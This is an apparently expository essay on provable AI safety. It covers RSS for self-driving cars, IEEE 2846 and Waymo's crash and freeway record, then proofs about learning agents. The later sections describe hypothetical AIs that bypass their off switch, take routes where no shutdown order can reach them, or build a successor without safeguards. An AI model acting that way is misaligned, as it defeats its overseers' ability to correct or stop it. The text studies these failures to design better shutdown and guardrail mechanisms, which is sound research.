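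The difficult part is finding a value for *e*. Engineers can estimate an upper limit by testing. If they observe *N* independent steps in realistic conditions and see no departure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that *e* is below about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one departure in 95 percent of such tests. Showing that *e* is below one in a million takes about 3 million steps without a departure, or five weeks at one step per second. Showing that it is low enough for the one-year guarantee would take about 300 years, or just under four months with a thousand copies running at once. Engineers can also calculate a limit from models of the parts and their measured properties, such as the fatigue load of ball bearings, which Omohundro finds in an engineering handbook.

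Both methods work best for faults that occur at random and that somebody would notice. The error at Thule was different, because the moon does not rise at random. Tests done before the moon came into the radar's view would have suggested a tiny *e*, but a departure from the model was certain once it appeared, so no value of *e* below 1 would have been valid for that step.

Testing measures how often the model fails by accident, but an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions in which it fails. Omohundro accepts that test results give a valid bound only if later use resembles the tests, so he wants proofs that cover every attack by a specified class of adversary. But *e* must then include the probability that a real attacker can do something outside that class, and years of operation without an attack provide little evidence about that probability.

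Engineering rules have the same weakness. Omohundro points to the world's five million bridges as evidence that engineers already have reliable models, and he wants AI to prove that its designs follow the engineers' rules. A critic replied that those rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, but that someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still has a fatal flaw. A proof that a design follows the rules is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the design comes from an AI that may be hostile, even though the proof is just as valid.

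### Is it enough to state the assumptions?

Supporters reply to many of these objections that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit. They are right that every approach depends on assumptions. For example, a developer who relies on tests of a chatbot assumes that future conversations will resemble the tests.

But the two kinds of assumption fail in different ways. If engineers test the tank outdoors for a year, rain will fall into it even if nobody thought of rain, whereas a model contains only what somebody put into it. This is why Smith regarded proof as an addition to real-world experience, never a replacement for it. Proof does cover rare combinations that a year of testing may never produce, such as Paulson's 26 leaves.

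The assumptions behind a formal model are also not all written down in a useful form. "Water enters by no other route" is a single line, but to check it the reader still has to think of rain, a second pipe and a neighbour's hose. The designers at Thule never wrote down "there is no moon" as an assumption to check. Every model rests on the general assumption that whatever it leaves out makes no difference, but writing that down does not reveal which omission is dangerous.

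The machine in use may also differ from the one described in the proof. Critics point out that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser cannot easily check that its wiring matches the verified design, and that the user of an online chatbot cannot check anything at all. Supporters propose cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. These help against a swapped certificate, but only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

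Stating assumptions is still an advantage. Once someone has written down that rain adds at most 0.5 units per step, a meteorologist can dispute the figure, an engineer can measure it, and a monitor can watch for exceptions. None of them can do this with an assumption hidden in a network's training data. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling: listing the possible dangers and asking directly why each would or would not be a problem. This takes less work than a proof and is no more likely to overlook a factor such as the moon. A proof is worth the extra work mainly where known dangers can combine in more ways than people can examine, as they do in software.

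### Turning the idea into tools

ARIA, the British agency for which Dalrymple developed his proposal, funds this work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The aim in its first thesis, from 2024, is a quantified limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero. Part of the programme pays researchers to develop a language for writing world models. The language is meant to express both ordinary probabilities and cases where nobody can justify a single probability.

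Supporters expect AI to help people write these models faster by suggesting additions and finding cases that people missed. They don't want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or hostile AI could then leave out the danger that the model is supposed to cover. People would have to be able to read and check the finished model.

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the approach as vaporware and asked for a demonstration. A defender agreed that there was no compelling one yet, but said that "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" was less than a year old and that the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. An informative test would fix in advance a model of, say, part of an electricity grid, then count how often the real grid did something the model ruled out. The count would estimate *e* for normal operation, though not for a grid under attack.

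## How does a safety proof for self-driving cars choose its assumptions?

A self-driving car shares the road with people whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly. If its world model allowed everything they could physically do, the car would never drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way round this problem, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

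They begin with a car on a busy highway that has other cars on every side. Whatever it does, a neighbour could swerve into it, so no proof can show that it will never be in a collision. Human drivers are in the same position, and the law asks them only to take reasonable care. RSS is an attempt to state reasonable care mathematically, starting from five rules:

- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
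- Give way when necessary, even to someone who should have given way to you.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, do so.

### The safe following distance

The first rule leads to a formula. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither reverses. The gap between them is safe if the rear car can still stop in time when the front car suddenly brakes. This depends on six quantities:

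- *v*, the speed of the rear car;
- *u*, the speed of the front car;
- *ρ*, the rear car's response time;
- *a*, the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- *b*, the least braking the rear car applies after that;
- *B*, the hardest braking the front car applies.

The safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, calculated from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which counts in the rear car's favour because the front car keeps moving while it stops.

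Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car responds within 1 second, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes by at least 4 m/s². In the worst case, it travels 31 metres before braking and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs another 128 metres to stop, for a total of 159 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it travels at least 75 metres before it stops, so the safe distance is 84 metres.

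A proof by induction, like the one for the water tank with a backup controller, shows that a car keeping this distance never hits the one in front. While the gap is longer than *d*, the rear car may drive in any way within its limits. Once the gap becomes too short, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to accelerate at no more than *a* until the response time is over and then brake at *b* or more. The formula gives it just enough room to do this without a collision. When the gap is safe again, the argument repeats.

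Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their invariant is that the rear car, braking at *b*, would stop no further along the road than the front car braking at *B*. They also proved that *d* is the minimum safe distance. If the gap is even slightly shorter, some behaviour within the stated limits leads to a collision.

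### One proof, several distances

The theorem holds for any suitable value of *B*, but a car must use a specific one. The table shows how this choice changes the example. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Safe following distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
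| 6 m/s² | 75 m | 84 m | about 1,200 |
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 103 m | about 1,000 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 114 m | about 900 |
| No limit | 0 m | 159 m | about 660 |

Every row uses the same proof but a different judgement about how hard other drivers might brake, which mathematics cannot settle. A car that assumes a limit of 6 m/s² will sometimes follow a driver who brakes harder than that. A car that assumes no limit must leave enough room for the car ahead to stop instantly, which is safest but nearly halves the traffic a lane can carry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that many highway drivers keep less than 45 metres from the car ahead at this speed, so people already accept more risk than any of these rows allows.

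Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as a logic of obligations and permissions. It says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

Engineers have more control over the numbers that describe their own car. If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² or more, the safe distance behind a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s² falls from 103 metres to 39. Engineers can test their own car's response time and brakes on a track, but not the brakes of the car in front.

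### Conditions that the formula leaves out

The 2017 proof of the formula assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is sure to (*b* < *B*). Under this condition, the two cars are closest either at the start or once both have stopped, so the proof checks only those two moments. The condition is easy to miss because it appears in the middle of the proof but not in the statement of the result.

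Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, showed that without it the formula can give too short a safe distance. Suppose the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The rear car would stop in 95 metres and the front car in 112.5, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car accelerates for the first second while the front car is already braking. The gap shrinks by 3 metres in that second and by another 4.5 before the two speeds are equal. If the cars start less than 7.5 metres apart, they collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

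Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case. Strauss and Mitsch instead list *b* < *B* among the conditions of their theorem. This shows how machine checking can catch an unstated condition that a human reader might miss, since a theorem prover cannot complete the proof without it.

A theorem prover cannot determine the value of *b*, which depends on tyres, brakes, slope and weather. Some of these can change during an emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues calculate that the safe distance between two cars travelling at 25 m/s can range from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. A single value of *b* that covered every case would require gaps too long for the car to be useful on a dry road.

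Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many small classes, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "hill with patches of ice", and prove a safe distance for each. The car then has to recognise which class it is in. If it is wrong, the proof it relies on doesn't apply to the actual conditions. Uncertainty remains, but most of it is about how often the car misjudges the conditions, which engineers can study separately.

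### No collisions and no blame

RSS extends the same reasoning to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. Its most ambitious theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "Utopia", is that no collisions occur if *all* road users, including pedestrians, follow the rules and stay within the assumed limits on braking and acceleration. Strauss and Mitsch checked only cars moving along the same lane, in the same or opposite directions, and left sideways movement for later work.

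Real road users don't all follow the rules, so a manufacturer needs a guarantee about its own car. The usual guarantee is that a car following RSS is never to blame for an accident. This is weaker than it sounds, because RSS *defines* a road user as responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response. A car that always makes the proper response is therefore blameless by definition, and this would be true even if much worse rules determined the proper response.

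Two other results are more substantive. A car that follows the rules will not hit the car ahead as long as that car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. And if two road users collide when nothing blocked their view, at least one of them broke the rules. When something was hidden from view, neither of them may be to blame. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind, whose view was blocked, runs into the stationary car. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the swerving driver was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The swerving driver broke the rules but was not in the collision.

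The difference between blame and harm is clearest when an assumption fails. Suppose the rear car in the first example assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² and stays 84 metres behind the car in front. When a child runs into the road, the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 45 metres. The rear car has 129 metres to stop in, but needs 159 if it performs only as well as its stated limits require. In that case it hits the stationary car at about 15 m/s, or 56 kilometres per hour. Under RSS, the rear car is blameless, provided it had no room to swerve, and the driver in front broke the rules by braking harder than the assumed limit, even though doing so saved the child.

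With *B* set at 10 m/s², the same crash would have been impossible. The choice of *B* therefore determines both how many such crashes can happen and who is responsible for them. A manufacturer that chose its own value would have a reason to choose a low one, because its cars would get through traffic faster and other drivers would be to blame for more of the collisions.

### Is "not at fault" a kind of safety?

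In September 2024 David Manheim, who supports work on guaranteed safe AI, used RSS to answer people who doubted that proofs could be useful in the physical world. His post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, outlines a safety argument in which engineers would run the car's software on a verified operating-system kernel, measure how often the car's sensors fail, and place simple, proven code between the driving neural network and the controls, so that the car could do only what RSS permits.

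Manheim originally wrote that if other cars obeyed the law, self-driving cars following RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A commenter called this an obvious falsehood, because the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the road's layout even if every sensor worked. The commenter also said that RSS did not mention pedestrians. Manheim replied that the 2017 paper has a section on them, but the commenter objected that this section assumes pedestrians also follow RSS, and that real pedestrians do not.

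The paper's assumptions about pedestrians depend on where they are. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority. Someone standing there who takes half a second to react, and accelerates and brakes at no more than 2 m/s², can move only half a metre before stopping, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. At a crossing, a car with a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must brake if it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible if it has no room and hits them.

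Manheim replied that he had claimed only that a safe car would not *cause* accidents. The commenter doubted that either of them inherently cared about responsibility, and had understood the post to say that proofs could rule out certain *outcomes*. The commenter thought a car with inaccurate assumptions about pedestrians could drive recklessly among them and still satisfy the theorem. Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" in the disputed sentence, which now also makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. He argued that safety among many people only ever means that each of them behaves in a way that doesn't cause harm, not that no harm occurs. An AI that had to prevent all harm around it would need the power to control everyone else.

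The commenter was right about the original sentence, and the correction matters because "cause" turns a claim about outcomes into one about conduct. Manheim is right that one cannot reasonably demand more than good conduct from a single car, since no car can stop a drunk driver from hitting it. But good conduct counts as safety only if the rules account for mistakes that people really make. Drivers slow down near schools because children run into the road, whether or not the children are at fault. Under a rule that let cars assume children would stay off the road, cars could kill more children without being at fault.

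The computer scientist Tom Dietterich raised a different objection. A car has to recognise when it meets something its designers never considered, such as a new kind of scooter or a kangaroo, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved and suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety apart from whatever the assumptions fail to cover. He proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim agreed with this as a general claim and added the phrase to his title.

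Measuring how often sensors fail also requires an assumption, that separate systems fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one fatal error per billion hours, which would take about a billion hours of data to confirm directly. They hope to need only about 100,000 hours by using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both miss it together about once in a billion hours. But fog or an unfamiliar object could make both systems fail at once, and the calculation would then be wrong however carefully engineers had measured each system.

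### A standard that lists assumptions without values

Manufacturers that choose their own assumptions may choose very different ones. IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, addressed this in 2022 with IEEE 2846, *Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior*. The group that wrote it had members from carmakers, taxi and ride services, suppliers, universities and governments. According to an IEEE status report (2022), Jack Weast of Intel chaired the group for more than two years, followed by Francesca Favaro of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, as acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. Weast was one of the three people who found the gap in the RSS formula. Intel owned Mobileye, so a company behind one of the models had a leading part in the standard.

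The standard describes common situations and lists what a safety model must at least take into account in each. An overview from IEEE (2022) includes these:

| Situation | Other road user | What the model must set a limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | The one in front | Hardest braking |
| Driving between two others | The one behind | Greatest acceleration, least braking, longest response time |
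| Driving beside someone | The one alongside | Sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Someone crossing the road | A pedestrian or cyclist | Speed, how fast they change direction, response time |

The entry for driving behind another car is *B* in the RSS formula, the hardest the car in front is assumed to brake. The standard requires a model to have such a limit but doesn't specify whether it should be 6, 8 or 10 m/s². It also sets no pass mark for any situation. The assumptions are supposed to describe "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This excludes very little, because someone brakes at 10 m/s² every day and the definition includes no rate below which a designer may ignore such behaviour.

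When the group prepared its overview in January 2022, it knew of only two rules in force that contained such assumptions. A German regulation lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 114 metres in the example. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane-keeping treats any braking by the system itself above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

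Better data would narrow the choice, but somebody would still have to decide how many of the faster pedestrians the car must be ready for. The group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. IEEE reports average walking speeds at crossings of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, a top speed of 4.6 m/s in one study of people crossing illegally, and 12.4 m/s for a running pedestrian in another source. A car designed to allow for every pedestrian running at 12.4 m/s could hardly drive through a town, while one designed for 1.9 m/s would be unprepared for anyone running for a bus.

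A companion document, numbered 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes ways to find and check values for a given situation. IEEE's working group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard's main benefit is that it makes omissions visible. A regulator can ask any manufacturer what it assumes about the braking of the car ahead and compare the answers, even if the manufacturers use quite different models.

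### What the crash record adds

The alternative to a proof is to let the cars drive and count the crashes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered hopeless. By their estimate, human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles. They wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Demonstrating either rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three times as many miles, by the same calculation as for errors in a world model.

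Waymo now compares its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer serious crashes over its driverless miles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an analysis of federal data which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was still falling.

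Injury crashes are common enough for such a comparison, but fatal accidents are much rarer. By the 2017 estimate, human drivers would have about ten fatal accidents in 300 million miles. A car a hundred times safer would average 0.1, and one a thousand times safer would average 0.01. Both cars would most likely have none, so 300 million miles of driving would not be enough to show which was safer.

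The crash record has an advantage over RSS because it includes harm whoever is to blame. If a Waymo car brakes correctly and a human driver runs into it, the figures include the crash. They also include every crash caused by ice, a sensor fault or something no designer thought of. RSS is Mobileye's model, so Waymo's figures don't test the theorem, but they measure how often people get hurt, which the theorem leaves open.

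An average can still hide a particular danger. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

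These events are compatible with the 82 percent, which is an average over all the company's driverless miles. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025 and paused its freeway service the following May, so it had less than a year's experience there. Near misses also don't add to a count of injuries. But harmless incidents are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Even if a dozen cars had entered closures without hurting anyone, the chance of an injury each time could be as high as 22 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The department therefore had good reason to act before a worker was hit.

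The closures also show that passing a test may reveal little about whether a repair works. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo returned to freeways in July after making corrections, but the problem came back in November.

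A proof that the car keeps a safe following distance would not have prevented this, because a car can keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead while both drive into a closed lane. Engineers could add the rule "never enter a closed lane" and prove that the planning software obeys it, but the proof would assume that the car recognises closed lanes, which the recalled software failed to do. The RSS theorem does cover the case where the car ahead brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is accelerating, even if this has never happened to any car in the fleet. The theorem also still holds if the driving network changes, as long as the code that enforces the safe distance stays the same.

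Fleet data can make the theorem more useful by testing its assumptions. A car that measures the speed of the vehicle ahead can record every time that vehicle brakes harder than *B*. Such events are far more common than crashes, so within weeks a fleet could give a regulator an estimate of how often vehicles brake harder than each proposed value of *B*.

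## What can be proved about an AI that learns how the world works?

In the proofs about the water tank and the self-driving car, people supplied the world model. When an AI learns its world model from data, nobody can list in advance the facts its safety will depend on. Proofs about such systems instead make assumptions about which hypotheses the AI considers and what prior it gives them, meaning the probability it assigns to each before seeing any data.

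### Why a machine might let people switch it off

Stuart Russell's "provably beneficial" AI would try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason.

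In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching the robot off is worth 0. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to *U* = 10 and 0.3 to *U* = −20.

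| The robot's choice | If *U* is 10 | If *U* is −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

If the person always chooses correctly, they stop the action exactly when it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that aims to benefit the person then does at least as well by waiting as by any alternative. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

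A robot that is uncertain of *U* can gain by waiting even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* on average, which is more than the 1 from acting at once as long as *e* is below 46 percent. A robot that is certain of *U* waits only if the person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for people of limited rationality, where the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

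Deferring to people is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot with too much uncertainty would ask about everything and be too inefficient to be useful. Deference also depends on a further condition, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces to the original paper. If the robot can learn *U* in some other way, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn *U*, and only then decide.

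### A prior that excludes the truth

Now suppose that *U* is really −20, but the programmers made a mistake and the robot considers only two possibilities, 10 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. By the robot's calculation, acting at once is worth 7.6 on average. If it assumes that the person makes a mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only about 7.52, so it bypasses the switch. Seeing the person reach for the switch wouldn't correct the robot, because under both of its hypotheses the person could only be making a mistake.

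*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games built around errors of this kind. In the first, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. In one case in ten, the AI's formula for the person's reward contains a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all games. Since the person can't gain more than 2 in any game, they expect to lose overall.

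An off switch that the AI may ignore changes nothing, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the engineers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can make an average gain of 0.9. But if the AI can reach the risky outcome by a route where nobody can give the order, the faulty AI takes that route and the losses return. Carey also tried rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward made even a correct AI shut down, and a reward that exactly offset what the AI lost by shutting down failed as soon as avoiding the switch brought a tiny benefit.

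The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is correct in all these games, but its condition isn't met. An off switch is meant for cases where the designers made a mistake, and that mistake could be in the prior or the reward formula. Carey therefore prefers shutdown mechanisms that depend on fewer assumptions, for example only that one small verified module works correctly. The backup controller for the water tank is one such mechanism.

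### Planning for the worst plausible world

An AI can also be uncertain about what its actions will lead to. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that responds to this uncertainty with caution. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and tries to get as much as possible. It starts with a possibly infinite list of world models, each with a prior probability above zero. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the observation and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called posteriors.

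At every step the agent does the following:

- It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their posteriors add up to more than a fixed share β, such as 95 percent.
- For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
- It chooses the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.
- It may instead let a mentor choose the action. The mentor is a person, or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is more likely to do this when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's cautious estimate, and always does so if every plan has a worst case of zero.

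Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof compares the true world model with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits both models equally well, so the second model's posterior stays at a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the second model among those the agent considers, any plan that would cause the event immediately has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent either prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

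The designers only need to know that a computer could recognise the event from the agent's history within certain limits of time and memory, and do not have to define the event themselves. In a forum post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*), Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

The price is in the size of β. If the twin's prior is *w*, the agent avoids being the first to cause the event with probability at least

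1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

Suppose *w* is one in 100,000. For this bound to reach 95 percent, β must be 0.9999995. The agent then has to prepare for the worst case among models that together hold all but half a millionth of its probability. If β is only 0.95, the bound is negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

A second theorem shows that, despite this caution, the agent's expected reward eventually exceeds the mentor's or comes arbitrarily close to it, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. But the theorem gives no timescale. Cohen writes in his post that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, commented that such an agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. The guarantee that the agent will not be the first to cause a disaster also covers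 every other sufficiently simple new event, including good ones, so the agent will leave new kinds of success to its mentor too.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect from a simpler design. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It maximises its expected reward as usual, except that a mentor takes over whenever this drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

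Suppose *L* is 999. If the agent gives probability *p* to receiving −999 from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − 1,000*p*. A probability of one in 500 is therefore enough for the agent to bring in a mentor.

The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program can generate, including those in which the agent gets the worst reward forever after some simple event. Suppose a program of *K* bits can recognise an event from the agent's history. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *C* is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Their result holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's holds only with high probability and depends on the prior probability the agent gives to the true world model.

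They also bound how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. Each step has a shortfall between 0 and 1, and the expected total of the squared shortfalls over *T* steps grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) log *T*. The average per step therefore shrinks to zero, and this result gives a rate, which Cohen and Hutter's does not.

The two theorems are in tension, however, because the bound on the shortfall also grows with the square of *L*. One of its terms is 6(*L* + 1)²*T*^(2/3). With *L* at 999, this term alone exceeds *T*, the largest possible total shortfall, until *T* reaches about 2 × 10²⁰, which would take 7 billion years at a thousand steps per second. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles *L* and makes the wait 64 times longer. The agent may well perform decently much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

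Ebtekar and Cohen list other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. The mentors must stay safe even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

### Bounding the risk of a single action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) puts the caution in a guardrail separate from the agent. Any AI may propose an action, and the guardrail rejects it if the probability of harm could be too high. But this probability depends on the true theory of the world, which nobody knows.

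They compare the problem to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule the member who holds it. Acting on the *highest* estimate of harm is safe, because that estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. If the theories are not equally plausible, the guardrail should ideally ignore the implausible ones, and the theorems show how it can do this without discarding the true one.

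The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 1, provided its prior probability is above zero. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. After some number of observations, this prediction is never lower than the true probability of harm.

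The proof is short. Eventually the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. If a rival theory still has a larger product of posterior and predicted harm, it must predict more harm than the true theory does, so adopting its prediction errs on the safe side.

The method can fail before that point. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.3, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.05. The products are 0.03 and 0.045, so the guardrail selects the rival and reports a risk of 0.05, when the true risk is six times as high. The theorem holds only in the limit, so it can't be used to work out how many observations are enough.

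### When each observation depends on the last

When an AI acts in the world, its data are not independent, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. It shows that the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far, although the theory may never come to dominate.

To see why, consider 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner assigns probability 0.5 to the true theory and 0.5 to a rival theory that gives heads a probability of 0.9. The inverse then starts at 2. Averaging over both theories, the learner expects heads with probability 0.7.

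- After heads, the true theory's posterior is 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.36, and the inverse is 2.8.
- After tails, it is 0.5 × 0.5/0.3, or about 0.83, and the inverse is 1.2.

Since the coin is fair, the average of the two is 2, the inverse's starting value. In general, Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse by *Q*(*z*)/*P*(*z*), where *z* is the observation, *P*(*z*) is its true probability and *Q*(*z*) is the probability the learner gave it. Averaging weights each outcome's factor by *P*(*z*), which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of *Q*(*z*) over the outcomes that can really occur. That sum is at most 1, so the inverse never rises on average, no matter how the observations depend on each other.

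A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average seldom becomes large. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the price had a better than 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it when it got there, and make a profit on average. But nobody can profit on average from a price that doesn't rise on average. More generally, the chance that the inverse ever reaches 1/*d* times its starting value is at most *d*. Turned the right way up again, this says:

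*With probability at least 1 − d, the posterior of the true theory never falls below d times its prior.*

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01, and *d* is 0.05. The inverse of its posterior starts at 100 and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 2,000. So with probability at least 95 percent, the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.0005. The guardrail can drop every theory below this floor and take the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. As long as the true theory is among them, the true risk is no higher. At most 2,000 theories can remain, since their posteriors add up to no more than 1.

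The bound holds at all times simultaneously, for every action the AI might propose, and requires no minimum amount of data. This makes it much stronger than the first theorem. The 95 percent is a probability over the data that the true theory might produce, so it does not necessarily justify 95 percent confidence in the bound after seeing a particular data set.

### Why the guardrail may block everything

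Taking the highest prediction of up to 2,000 theories can be extremely cautious. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 0.0006 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to an action doing harm, while all the others assign 0.0001. The average risk, weighted by posterior, is about 0.0006, but the guardrail's estimate is 0.9.

More data may not help. If the alarming theory differs from the true one only about an action that nobody has tried, ordinary observations cannot tell them apart, just as they cannot tell the true world model from its twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof. Only trying the action could distinguish them, and the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail is therefore hard to use here because of the same kind of theory that makes the agent safe in that proof.

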